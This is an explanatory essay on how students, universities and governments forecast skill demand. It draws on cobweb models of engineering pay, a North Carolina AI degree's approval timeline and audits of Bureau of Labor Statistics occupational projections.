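# Why education systems misjudge skill demand during technology waves, and what that means for AI

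## Skill demand, training time and three kinds of error

Skill demand is the number of workers with a given skill whom employers would hire at each level of pay. A new technology can shift it within a year or two. Training takes longer. Most American students need four to five years to finish a bachelor's degree, and a university usually spends another one to two years setting up a new degree. So students, colleges and governments have to guess, years ahead, which skills employers will pay for. They have done this for engineers since the 1950s, later for programmers and data scientists, and now for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the guesses were badly wrong. Most of the research on these guesses is American, but there are useful studies from France, India, Latin America and the United Kingdom.

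The training lag is the time between choosing a course and being ready to work in the field it leads to. If people could retrain in a month, hardly anyone would need a forecast of skill demand.

### What counts as a shortage

Predictions about skills usually reach the public as warnings of a shortage, a word economists use more narrowly than employers do. To an economist, a shortage exists when employers want more workers than are available at current pay. David Blank and George Stigler of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, argued in the 1950s that pay should then rise, so pay can be used to test claims of a shortage. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a polemical book that relies on their work, points out that scientists' pay had not risen as those claims implied.

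Employers often use "shortage" to mean any difficulty in hiring. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) puts "shortages" in quotation marks and translates the word as "high wages".

Can a shortage last? Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense one can exist at all, and Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, followed with a model. Suppose pay rises in proportion to the gap between the number of engineers employers want, D, and the number available, S:

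dp/dt = k(D − S)

Here p is pay and k measures how fast employers react. Suppose demand grows by g workers a year, and each unit rise in pay closes the gap by c workers. The gap then settles at g/(kc). It stays open as long as demand keeps growing, even though pay keeps rising. The gap is smaller where employers react faster.

Unfilled posts alone are weak evidence of a shortage of qualified people. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, roughly a quarter of the tenure-track posts that computing departments tried to fill in 2025 stayed empty, mainly because qualified candidates turned down offers.

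### Who decides how many people train

The number of people who train for an occupation results from separate decisions by students, departments, state governments, employers and immigration authorities, who look at different information.

When students choose a subject, they consider current pay, news about jobs and advice from parents and teachers. Many also see occupational projections, which are official estimates of employment in an occupation some years ahead, under stated assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) lists students, parents and careers counsellors among its users. State agencies build local projections from the national ones, and policymakers use both when they fund training. An error in the national figures therefore reaches most of the people making these decisions and pushes them all in the same direction.

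Departments decide what to teach and how many students to take. They know their own application numbers and class sizes well, but they rely on counts of job adverts, sometimes from a consultancy, to judge the job market. They also face capacity limits, which are caps on places set by staff, rooms, budgets or admission rules.

A public university usually needs a state board's agreement before it opens a new degree. The boards' role has weakened since the mid-1990s with looser regulation and smaller budgets, but SHEEO (2021), the association of state higher education executives, found that they remain involved. The Indiana Commission for Higher Education's *New Degree Program Proposal for Public Institutions* requires a university to set out the federal job outlook, recent job adverts, evidence of student interest and the output of competing programmes. The university must also estimate graduates'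 pay, where figures exist, at six points up to thirty years after graduation, although nobody can know the thirty-year figure for a degree that does not exist yet.

Employers decide how many people to hire and what to pay them. They know their current vacancies, but few can say much about their vacancies in five years. They take part in the approval process mainly through letters of support, which don't commit them to hiring anyone. Indiana asks for at least five external letters.

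Countries can avoid the training lag by admitting skilled workers from abroad. The United States expanded temporary visas for these workers in 1990. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the number of engineers has since been able to adjust within about a year, the time it takes to apply in the annual visa round.

### One degree, from proposal to first graduates

The Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, a large public university, is a good case to follow because its paperwork is public. The dates below come from UNC Charlotte's *Request to Establish a New Academic Degree Program* (2025) and launch announcement, and from the approval letter by Harrison (2025), a vice president of the state university system. The 2030 graduation date was calculated by addition.

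| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | Employers post 6,508 AI-related jobs in North Carolina, the university's main evidence of demand |
| February 2025 | EAB, a consultancy, reports on those adverts |
| Spring 2025 | The university applies to the state system |
| 18 September 2025 | The system's Board of Governors approves the degree |
| August 2026 | Planned start, with 55 students in the first year |
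| 2027 | Expected completion of a building extension with new faculty offices |
| Spring 2030 | Graduation for a 2026 first-year student who finishes in four years |
| 2030–31 | Planned enrolment reaches 400 |

More than five years separate the last of those adverts from the first graduates, even if those students finish in four years. Many will probably take longer. Among people who finished a first bachelor's degree at a public university in 2015–16, the median time from first enrolling was 56 months, and only 39% took 48 months or less, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. At that pace, a typical student from the first class will finish in spring 2031. A few students will graduate earlier, because the university admits transfer students and lets its own students switch into the new degree, which can share 80% to 92% of its coursework with an existing AI concentration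 in computer science. Larger classes will graduate much later. Someone who joins when the programme reaches 400 students will finish in about 2034, ten years after the first adverts.

Charlotte got through approval quickly. Auburn University's *Create a Degree Program* gives 10 to 18 months as the typical approval time there, partly because proposals have to wait for meetings. Auburn's trustees meet seven times a year, and Alabama's state commission reviews proposals four times a year. In Texas, the state's stage alone takes two to three months for a bachelor's degree with at least half new content, and six to nine months for a doctorate, according to the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Approval Process Flowcharts*. The University of North Texas allowed up to 26 months for the whole process (UNT, 2016).

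Private universities can move faster. Rice University's computer science department began work on an AI major in spring 2024 and hoped to offer it as early as fall 2025, according to The Rice Thresher's *New AI major proposed for fall 2025* (2025). Approved programs can also start late. North Carolina A&T State University won approval for a similar degree in 2024 and planned to open it in fall 2025, but the opening was delayed by at least a year.

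Hiring also follows a yearly schedule. Under Eastern Connecticut State University's *Timeline for Instructional Faculty Searches*, departments ask in February for searches that begin the next autumn, so a new lecturer would normally start teaching about eighteen months after the request. Miami University's *Hiring Procedures for Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty* similarly calls for a staffing plan each spring for the following academic year. Charlotte planned for one new teaching post at the start, one more each following year and two in the fifth year, with existing staff covering the rest.

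The approval process also delays recruitment. Auburn may advertise a new degree only after the state commission acknowledges the proposal, and it must state that approval is pending.

### Three kinds of error

A plan like Charlotte's can go wrong in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The forecast of demand can be wrong, with employers wanting far fewer or far more people than planners expected. Around 1990, many Americans in science policy expected a massive shortage of scientists and engineers. By the time The Scientist published *Pundits Foresee Stiffer Job Competition In Academia*, critics were attacking the idea "on many fronts", and labour economists had moved to the more modest view that universities might have to compete harder for good faculty.

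Even when a forecast is right, graduates can arrive too late or too many at once. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science in North America, 12.8% more than the year before, while enrolment was falling. Those graduates had entered in the early 2020s, so supply peaked after students' interest had begun to decline. The degree count doesn't show whether employers had room for them. When students choose a field by its current pay but graduate years later, shortages and surpluses can keep alternating, a pattern economists call a cobweb cycle.

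A single university can't easily see crowding. Charlotte cited the same 6,508 adverts to support both its own degree and North Carolina A&T's, and concluded that there was ample demand for both. That may be right, but Charlotte alone already produces over 600 computer science graduates a year, who can apply for many of the same jobs, and universities in neighbouring states can also count some of those adverts.

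Finally, planners can get the number and the date right and still teach the wrong things. Skill obsolescence is the loss of a skill's market value as technology changes. It threatens specific skills, which are useful mainly in one occupation or with one tool, more than general skills, which are useful in many occupations. Programming is a current example. *UNC Charlotte breaks enrollment record for third consecutive year* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that 103 students enrolled in fall 2026 in the university's new online computer science degree with a concentration in AI-assisted software engineering. Students who learned to program in 2022 got little or no training in this, and a more accurate forecast of the number of programmers would not have changed that.

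New AI degrees face the same risk. Alabama A&M University designed its AI degree before ABET, the main American accreditor for engineering and computing, had criteria for such degrees (*Proposal for a New Degree Program*, 2025). Staff at Charlotte hold a general review of programmes every spring, but they will not start collecting data until 2029–30 on whether students can develop and apply machine learning models. The full programme review comes five to seven years after the degree opens.

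### Judging a past decision

Mistakes in planning look foolish in hindsight, so a fair judgment of planners depends on what they could have known when they decided and whether they used that information sensibly.

Alabama A&M's June 2025 proposal is a useful test case because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. The university cited federal figures showing 1,120 data scientists and 480 computer research scientists working in Alabama in 2023, along with Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that the two occupations would grow nationally by 36% and 26% by 2033. Those were the latest official projections, so the university is not to blame if they prove wrong. But if Alabama grows at the national rates, the two occupations together will add only about 530 jobs in ten years, or about 50 a year, not counting replacements for people who leave. Most of the research jobs also call for a master's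 degree. The proposal's claim of "strong demand" in the state therefore looks weak, and anyone could have worked this out in 2025.

Charlotte's evidence was mixed. UNC Charlotte's *New Academic Degree Program Request for Preliminary Authorization* (2025) cites EAB's finding that regional demand for AI professionals with bachelor's degrees grew by an average of 0.45% a month over three years, while demand for all bachelor's graduates fell by 0.80% a month. Over the three years, that compounds to a rise of about 18% and a fall of about 25%, which is a real reason to prefer the AI field. The university's other numbers are weaker evidence. The 15,625% rise in adverts for generative AI jobs from 2021 to 2024 started from almost none. The university also read the small number of existing AI degrees, fewer than 20 nationally in 2023, as a sign of unmet need, though it could equally mean that employers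 were content with computer science graduates.

A forecast should also be judged by its assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its projections are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". They assume full employment and leave out the business cycle, so a recession in 2030 would hurt that year's graduates without showing that the projection was badly made. A careless forecast can also come true by luck. Planners deserve some credit for making a choice that is easy to reverse, as Charlotte's partly is, because much of the coursework overlaps with computer science.

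### Who bears the cost

Forecasting errors often hurt people who did not make the forecast. Students take on debt and lose earnings while they study, and they lose more earnings afterwards if the expected jobs do not exist. UNC Charlotte expected its AI graduates to owe about $22,000 and start on about $84,000 a year. It took the salary figure from a recruitment firm's survey of data science and AI professionals, but graduates who end up in other jobs would still owe the same amount.

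Workers who lose a job and retrain for a promising field face the same costs with fewer working years left to recover them. Many can only study part-time, which lengthens the training lag. Alabama A&M's four-year degree takes a half-time student eight years.

Colleges can end up with staff and courses that too few students want. News From The States reported that Indiana's colleges cut or merged hundreds of degree programmes, most of them because of low numbers rather than a technology forecast. Indiana gives a new bachelor's degree up to ten years to reach its minimum number of graduates. Alabama checks after seven years and requires an average of 7.5 graduates a year. Both states count graduates, so a degree can pass even if its graduates fail to find work in the field.

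Taxpayers fund much of the teaching and many of the buildings. North Carolina is paying for the extension at Charlotte from its state budget, with 10,800 square feet of finished space and another 30,000 left as an empty shell. The university can use the space for other purposes, however, if AI enrolment is lower than expected.

When too few people train, employers have unfilled posts and must pay more. In the National Academy of Engineering's account of the engineering market, pay drops once the extra graduates arrive, so a surplus lets the employers who had complained of a shortage hire for less.

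## Engineers, 1950s to 1990s: enrolment that follows pay with a delay

For most of the decades after 1945, American policymakers worried that the country had too few engineers, apart from a brief scare about a surplus in the late 1940s. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) dates the peak of the worry to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Complaints of a shortage continued through the recession that followed, although some engineers were losing their jobs and demand for new engineering graduates had fallen (*How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958).

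### Checking the shortage against pay

Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, had already compared the shortage claims with pay and found that engineers' incomes had fallen relative to other people's over the previous 25 years. Even so, the number of engineers and chemists had grown from 52,000 in 1900 to 625,000 in 1950, according to the chapter *Factors Influencing the Demand for Engineers and Chemists*. Another chapter, *The Supply of Engineers*, suggests that students kept coming because an engineering degree still repaid its cost several times over. In 1950 the average engineer earned about $5,300 a year, and the average man with a high school education earned about $3,200.

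Blank and Stigler admitted a weakness in this comparison. It set engineers against the whole labour force, most of which had no degree, and against independent professionals, who train for longer. A student choosing a degree compares engineering with accounting or sales, but no long pay series existed for those. Starting salaries were available from the late 1940s, and new engineers' lead over other graduates had hardly changed since 1948. In 1954 new engineers started on $345 a month, against $310 to $328 for graduates in other fields. That lead was a good reason to study engineering, but if employers had been desperate for engineers, they would have had to widen it.

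Newspaper adverts gave the opposite impression. Display adverts for engineers took up about 31 square inches of a Sunday *New York Times* in spring 1950 and 2,248 in autumn 1955. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Advertisements for Engineers*, sorted them by company and found that defence contractors had bought most of the space. The government reimbursed those firms' recruitment costs in full. The space other companies bought hardly grew until late 1955.

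Arrow and Capron's model showed that a lasting shortage was possible in theory. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) applied the same idea to many linked markets, since engineers can do some of the work of mathematicians or physicists. If demand keeps growing in some of these markets, pay eventually rises in all of them but stays below the level that would fill every post. Even a lasting shortage should therefore come with rising pay, which is hard to reconcile with Blank and Stigler's figures, where engineers' pay does not rise relative to that of other graduates.

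Blank and Stigler also found some evidence that students followed pay. They ranked the four largest branches of engineering by growth in salaries, and then by growth in each branch's share of degrees about two years later. They chose that lag because students could still change branch until their second or third year. For salaries from 1934 to 1939 and degrees from 1936 to 1941, the two rankings were identical: mechanical, chemical, electrical, civil. The match was close again in the 1940s, but not in the early 1930s. With only four branches, identical rankings would occur by chance one time in 24, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

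### Freeman's cobweb model

In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), the Harvard economist Richard Freeman modelled how this delay produces a cycle in starting pay. In the model, pay falls as the supply of engineers rises. Each entering class responds to pay at the time it enrols, but its response affects the job market only when it graduates k years later.

A stripped-down version shows the mechanism. Write w for the percentage gap between starting pay and its long-run level, and s for the percentage gap between the size of the graduating class and its long-run size:

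w(t) = −b × s(t)

s(t) = d × w(t − k)

Here b is how strongly supply lowers pay, and d is how strongly enrolment responds to pay. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

w(t) = −bd × w(t − k)

So every k years multiply the pay gap by −bd. The minus sign turns high pay into low pay and back again.

Suppose b = 0.4, d = 2 and k = 4, so bd = 0.8. Suppose also that a sudden increase in demand pushes pay 20% above its long-run level. The National Academy of Engineering gives the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example of such an increase in demand.

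| Years after the jump | Pay, relative to its long-run level | Size of the class entering that year, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% above | 40% above |
| 4 | 16% below | 32% below |
| 8 | 12.8% above | 25.6% above |
| 12 | 10.2% below | 20.5% below |
| 16 | 8.2% above | 16.4% above |

Pay stays high until the first large class graduates, so four classes in a row enrol because of it, and all four graduate into low pay. Employers complain of a shortage in the first four years and talk of a glut in the next four. A full cycle takes twice the delay between enrolment and graduation, which is eight years here.

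The swings die out if bd is less than 1, but this can be slow. In this example the pay gap is still half its original size after twelve years. If bd is exactly 1, the swings never end. If it is more than 1, each swing is larger than the one before until something outside the model, such as a capacity limit, stops the growth.

### Why the existing workforce dampens the swings

In the equations above, only the newest class affects pay, but in practice new engineers join a much larger workforce. American universities awarded about 28,600 first degrees in engineering a year in the early 1950s, less than 5% of the 625,000 engineers and chemists counted in 1950.

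Suppose instead that pay depends on the total number of engineers, that 5% of them leave each year, and that a class of normal size replaces them. A class 40% larger than normal then adds only 2% to the workforce. If each extra 1% of engineers lowers pay by 0.4%, the same b as before, pay falls by 0.8% instead of 16%. With the same d and k, this version produces no cycle. The pay gap takes about ten years to halve and never turns negative. Swings appear only when bd is above about 1.7, and they grow only when it is above about 9.

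Average pay in a large profession should therefore be fairly steady even when students are short-sighted. Starting pay probably swings more, because firms that cut back usually stop hiring before they lay people off.

Workers also move in and out of the profession without waiting for a degree. According to Kuehn and Salzman, only 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers in 2013, while between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had college degrees in other subjects.

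### Booms and busts in engineering

Engineering has nevertheless had booms and busts. According to one National Academies account, demand for engineers fell suddenly, which may have led many people to abandon years of training and take any job they could find. Enrolment then recovered, and by the early 1980s it had more than doubled in a decade. Industry paid enough to draw graduates away from doctorates, so engineering schools ran short of faculty as their classes filled up.

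Petroleum engineering is the clearest case, although it came after the 1990s. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, summarise a study of it by Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn. In the early 2000s, after decades of little hiring, oil companies raised starting pay. The number of graduates began to rise within two to three years, and by 2015 it was five times its 2005–06 level, more than the industry was hiring. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, had foreseen a surplus and tried to limit student numbers, but other departments admitted the students instead.

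Oil prices fell at about the same time. A student in 2011 who had correctly estimated how many others were training for the same jobs could still have graduated into a bad job market because of that fall, so a bust after a boom doesn't prove that students ignored the future.

### Students who look ahead

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen tested whether engineering students assume that today's pay will last. A first-year student in a crowded lecture hall can guess that many engineers will graduate in four years, and may choose another field. Economists say such students have forward-looking expectations, meaning that their guesses about future pay account for how many others are entering the field.

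Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, put this into a model. National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which reports on a workshop where they presented an earlier version, describes its four equations:

- Pay falls as the total number of engineers rises, and shifts with demand, for example when the country spends more on research and development.
- The number of engineers equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new entrants.
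- Career prospects equal the pay that students expect over a career in engineering, with later years counting for less.
- Entry depends on those prospects, on the appeal of other professions and on how many people entered the year before.

In this model, a large number of students already enrolled discourages new ones, which cannot happen in the simple cobweb.

They estimated it on American data from the Current Population Survey (a large household survey), the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation. They measured engineers relative to all college graduates, and research spending relative to GDP, so that general growth would not distort the results. Pay and enrolment affect each other, so they isolated changes in demand using defence research spending from three and four years earlier, which should affect students only through their job prospects.

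Nobody can observe what students expected, so Ryoo and Rosen tried models in which students predict future pay correctly, rely on past pay, combine the two, or look only at current pay, as in the cobweb model. They concluded that expectations were at least partly forward-looking, and that a model with such expectations fits the data reasonably well. Enrolment was also very sensitive to pay. A 1% rise in engineers' relative pay brought in 2.5% to 4.5% more students, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013).

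Even partial foresight makes the swings in the cobweb model shrink faster. If students in the worked example expect only half of today's pay gap to last until they graduate, the effective value of bd falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Pay that starts 20% above its long-run level is then 8% below it after four years and 3.2% above it after eight.

Enrolment can still swing when students foresee future pay. QuantEcon, a project that publishes code for economic models, simulated a version of Ryoo and Rosen's model. When pay is very sensitive to the number of engineers, an increase in demand raises entry at first, but entry then drops below its normal level as the extra engineers push pay down. In the simulation, entry is also weaker when training takes seven or ten years instead of four, because a fifth of the extra demand fades each year. About 41% remains after four years and only 11% after ten, so students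 facing longer training have less reason to enter.

The evidence that students anticipate future pay has limits. Pay usually changes slowly, so current pay is often a fair guess at future pay, and it can be hard to tell from the data which students look ahead and which go by current pay. Participants at the workshop added that the model left out immigration, and that students most need to know when demand will start to fall. Turning points show up in the statistics only years after they happen.

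### Biomedical PhDs and the NIH budget

PhD students wait longer to enter the job market, so they have to predict demand further ahead. Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. Biomedical scientists' relative pay rose and more students started PhDs. Many of them finished just as the budget stalled. From 2006, the number of new PhDs from American programmes generally exceeded the growth in related jobs each year, and graduates spent longer in temporary postdoctoral posts.

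Blume-Kohout and Clack tested whether these students anticipated future pay. They compared enrolment with biomedical scientists' pay in the year students enrolled and six years later, when those students might expect to finish. A 1% rise in current relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more new students, but pay six years later had no significant link with enrolment. The researchers concluded that the students behaved as the cobweb model assumes.

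That conclusion rests on eight yearly observations. The variables used to isolate changes in demand were also weak in the forward-looking tests. Their first-stage F-statistic, a measure of strength, was 5 to 7, and economists usually want at least 10. The tests could therefore easily have missed a real effect. A forward-looking student who enrolled in 2003 would also have had to foresee the recession of 2008–09.

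Their estimates also show how much the existing workforce matters. They found that a 10% increase in the number of biomedical scientists lowers relative pay by about 7.5%, so b is about 0.75. With d at 3.4, bd is about 2.5. If only the newest class affected pay, each swing would be about two and a half times as large as the last. But the pay figures cover everyone in the field, so one large class moves them much less.

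NIH money also affected enrolment directly. Universities used it to pay students as well as trained scientists, and each additional NIH-funded student was associated with about one extra new student that year. Someone offered a paid place can reasonably enrol whatever the job market will look like in six years. So part of the surplus of PhDs came from how the government paid for research, and would probably have appeared even if students had forecast pay quite well.

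### What students know about pay

Both theories assume that students know roughly what different jobs pay now. In *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2015), Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar tested this with an experiment on undergraduates at New York University. They asked students what graduates in different fields earned, what they expected to earn themselves, and how likely they were to choose each field. Then they told the students the true average earnings and asked again.

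Many students were wrong about average pay, and they revised their own expectations sensibly when they saw the correct figures. Expected earnings affected their choice of field, but personal taste mattered more. The experiment gave current pay figures to students at one expensive private university, so it can't show whether they would forecast a glut.

Even a modest effect of pay on each student's choice of field can produce large changes in enrolment. Engineering accounted for 8.9% of first degrees in the early 1950s, so if 1% of all students had switched into it from other fields, the engineering class would have grown by about 11%.

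Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested that students may also make poor choices about research careers because they overrate their own chances of a major discovery or a permanent post, even when they know that typical pay is low. Better pay statistics would not correct that overconfidence.

### Policy after the cobweb debate

The best-supported part of Freeman's account is that students respond strongly to pay, but the extra graduates arrive years later, whether or not the jobs are still there. Engineers, petroleum engineers and biomedical PhDs all fit this pattern, and computing students followed it after 1995. The evidence for regular, self-repeating cycles is much weaker, because a large workforce absorbs most of each new class and at least some students look ahead. Students' short-sightedness probably varies by field. The evidence for it is strongest, though still thin,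 among biomedical PhD students, who had the longest wait and the most public money on offer.

The disagreement matters because the two models call for different policies. If students simply follow current pay, a government can steady the market without forecasting demand, by encouraging entry when pay is low and classes are small and discouraging it when classes are large. If students already take crowding into account, the government can improve on their choices only if it knows more about future demand than students and employers do. Ryoo and Rosen drew that conclusion, and argued that without such knowledge, subsidies to train engineers ahead of demand are misplaced.

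The government's record gives little reason to think that it forecasts demand for scientists well. Freeman and Salzman recall that the National Science Foundation joined the 1980s warnings of a coming shortage of scientists, and that its head eventually apologised.

Under either model, subsidising training without creating jobs is risky. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003), a paper from the research institute RAND, warns that adding scientists and engineers is destabilising unless there are also more jobs at least ten years later. The NIH increase created jobs and trainees together, but the budget stopped growing before many of the trainees had finished.

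## Official forecasts of occupations, 1960s to 2000s: method and record

In the 1960s many governments believed they could forecast skill demand well enough to plan education around it. Economists calculated how many engineers, teachers and technicians a country's planned growth would require, and education ministries used the results to decide how many student places to open.

### From planned output to school places

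The American labour economist Herbert Parnes set out the manpower-requirements method, the usual approach to forecasting occupations, in a 1962 handbook for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's Mediterranean Regional Project then applied the method to education planning in Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia.

Planners using the method forecast each industry's output, Q, and multiply it by the number of workers per unit of output, L. That gives the industry's workforce. They multiply the workforce by the industry's staffing pattern, the share of its workers who belong to each occupation, s. Adding up all industries gives the number of workers needed in the occupation:

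N = sum over industries of (Q × L × s)

Planners then decide what schooling the occupation requires and subtract the trained people who will still be working. They convert the remaining need into school places, allowing for dropouts and for graduates who choose other jobs.

Any of these figures can be wrong. If output per worker grows 1% a year faster than planned, after ten years the industry needs about 9.5% fewer workers for the same output. The staffing pattern is the bigger worry for technical occupations, because a new technology can change it quickly and planners often had only an old census to use.

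Suppose an industry will have one million workers in ten years. Programmers make up 5% of its workers today, and planners expect that share to stay the same, but it rises to 8%. Suppose also that 28,000 of today's programmers will still be working then, and that half of the students who start a programming course become programmers.

| | Planned, with a fixed 5% share | Actual, with an 8% share |
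|---|---|---|
| Programmers needed in ten years | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Today's programmers still working | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| New programmers needed | 22,000 | 52,000 |
| Places needed each year | 4,400 | 10,400 |

The forecast of programmers is 37.5% too low, but the number of college places is 58% too low. The existing workforce is the same in both columns, so the whole error is in the number of newcomers. Colleges plan for newcomers, so an error that is tolerable in an employment forecast can be serious for them.

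The calculation leaves out pay. If programmers became scarce, their pay would rise and employers would find ways to use fewer of them. Participants at the workshop where Ryoo and Rosen presented their model listed some of these adjustments, according to the National Academies. Employers short of engineers with doctorates can give some of their work to technicians, buy software, move research abroad or hire less able people. When such engineers are plentiful, employers move some into sales or administration. A country therefore doesn't require a fixed number of engineers.

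In *The Practice of Manpower Forecasting* (1973), Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug compared forecasts from several countries with what happened later. Many were far off, and wrong assumptions about output per worker were a leading cause. The comparison is imperfect because governments acted on some of the forecasts, and a country that trains more engineers will probably employ more of them, whether or not it needed them.

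### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds a projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a more careful version of the same arithmetic. It projects employment and leaves others to decide how many people to train. According to *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), BLS analysts relied on informed judgement until 1960, when they published their first numerical projections, for broad groups of occupations only. In 1966 they published detailed projections using a large table of industries and occupations.

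By the 1990s the work had four main steps:

1. Analysts multiply the Census Bureau's population projections by the share of people who work or look for work, separately for 136 groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity.
2. They project the size of the economy and how spending divides between consumption, investment, government and trade.
3. They trace that spending back through the supply chain. Demand for cars creates demand for steel, which creates demand for iron ore and coal. Projected output per hour of work then turns each industry's output into employment.
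4. They multiply each industry's employment by its staffing pattern, after adjusting the pattern for changes they expect.

The fourth step depends heavily on judgement. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, explain how BLS tried to keep its analysts consistent. A change of 5% to 9% in an occupation's share of an industry counted as small, 10% to 19% as moderate, and 20% or more as significant. The programmers in the example above, whose share rises by 60%, would have been in the same class as an occupation whose share rose by 20%. BLS added classes for larger changes in the early 1990s.

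### What the audits found

After a projection's target year, BLS economists compare the projection with actual employment. The table combines Rosenthal's figures for four rounds of projections, Alpert and Auyer's for 1988–2000, and those in Wyatt's *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (2010). The average error is the average gap between projected and actual employment, as a percentage of actual employment, with every occupation counting equally.

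| Round | Occupations checked | Average error | Growth or decline projected correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 20.8% | 84% |
| 1970–80 | 64 | 22.4% | 78% |
| 1980–90 | 132 | 21.1% | 81% |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 24.0% | 72% |
| 1988–2000 | 338 | 23.2% | about 70% |
| 1996–2006 | about half of those projected | 31.4% | 67% |

The rounds are not strictly comparable because BLS kept changing its list of occupations, and its economists could check only those whose definitions had stayed roughly the same. The last round looks especially bad partly because a narrower definition of "manager" removed many people from that category. Still, Rosenthal concluded that accuracy had not improved through the mid-1980s rounds, despite better data and models.

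BLS did much better with broad groups. In the five rounds Rosenthal reviewed, every major group of occupations grew or shrank as projected, although the direction was easy to project because all of them grew except farming, forestry and fishing. BLS also projected large occupations more accurately than small ones. In the 1988–2000 round, the average error was 14.8% for occupations with more than 600,000 workers and 32.7% for those with 25,000 to 50,000. New technical occupations usually start small. For example, BLS expected the number of desktop publishers, who lay out pages on a computer, to grow from about 30,000 in 1996 to 53,000 in 2006, but it reached only 32,000.

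Alpert and Auyer also measured which steps caused the errors. When they recalculated the 1988–2000 projections with each industry's actual employment but kept the staffing patterns that BLS had projected, the average error fell only from 23.2% to 22.6%. Using the actual staffing patterns with the projected industry totals instead reduced it to 9.3%.

Many staffing errors came from overestimating or underestimating the effect of technology on jobs. BLS expected automation to hold down the number of labourers and machine operators, but their employment grew by 13.6% instead of the projected 1.1%. It thought barcode readers would slow the hiring of cashiers, but their number rose by 42%. In offices it made the opposite mistake and overestimated the number of secretaries, stenographers and typists by more than a million.

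### The million missing computer jobs

Alpert and Auyer found that BLS had underestimated computer-related employment in 2000 by about one million, although its projections for the computer occupations it listed were close. It projected 769,000 programmers and 617,000 systems analysts, a total of 1,386,000. The actual figures were 731,000 and 653,000, a total of 1,384,000.

The million workers missing from the projection were in three computer occupations that BLS added to its list between 1989 and 1998. Some held relabelled jobs. Until 1989, for instance, BLS counted computer engineers as electrical engineers, and its projection for electrical engineers turned out 246,000 too high. Subtracting that leaves a gap of roughly 750,000 people, about 31% of everyone in these occupations. A college that planned its computing courses from the 1988–2000 figures would still have planned for too few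 students.

The accuracy of the projection for programmers was also partly luck. It was only 5.1% too high, but the error would have been 27.5% with actual industry employment and projected staffing patterns, and 22.8% with actual staffing patterns and projected industry employment. Two large errors must have offset each other, so the close match does not prove that the method was sound.

In the 1996–2006 round, BLS erred in the other direction. It projected 1,301,200 new jobs in computer and data processing services, the industry that included software companies. According to Wyatt, the industry added 770,500, or 41% fewer. BLS had published the projection in 1997, and the dot-com boom and bust both fell within the ten years. BLS was right that the industry would be among the fastest-growing, which was useful to students who wanted to know whether computing was a growing field, but a university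 that used the figure to set its number of places would have planned for half a million jobs that never appeared.

### Comparison with simpler rules

An average error of 20% or 30% over a decade could still be respectable if nobody else could do better, so economists compare the projections with simple rules that anyone could apply.

Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, compared BLS projections with actual employment and criticized their accuracy. In 1981, BLS had only one round of data from a new survey of employers for most industries, so it could not measure trends and mostly assumed that staffing patterns would stay constant. It expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 28% of employment growth from 1978 to 1990, but they provided 52% of the growth up to 1989. It underestimated the number of managers by 3.4 million.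 Some analysts relied partly on these projections to predict that technology would increase low-skilled jobs relative to skilled ones.

Bishop and Carter, of Cornell University, found that extending the trends of 1972–80 would have given an average error of 6.5% across 12 broad occupational groups, against 13.3% for BLS. The comparison favors the simple rule, because it started from 1980 while BLS started from 1978, and because the 1980 recession happened to tilt the trend in the right direction. When Bishop and Carter allowed for the recession, which they considered the sounder approach, the error rose to 8.4%, still lower than that of BLS's 1981 projections. But BLS's earlier projections for 1966–75, which extended past staffing trends, had an average error of only 4.4%, so the results depended on how BLS treated staffing patterns.

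BLS has since done better than simple rules, but not by much. Wyatt compared its projections for 1996–2006 with four such rules, including one that assumed every occupation would keep its 1996 share of total employment. BLS beat all four on three of four measures. Weighted by occupation size, its average error was 15.3%, against 16.4% for the constant-share rule. But that rule was slightly better at predicting whether an occupation would grow or decline.

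In the 2008–18 round, BLS projections were more accurate than the constant-share rule for 413 occupations and less accurate for 324. BLS correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or decline 78% of the time. It was right only 52% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, which is more important to a student choosing between two growing fields.

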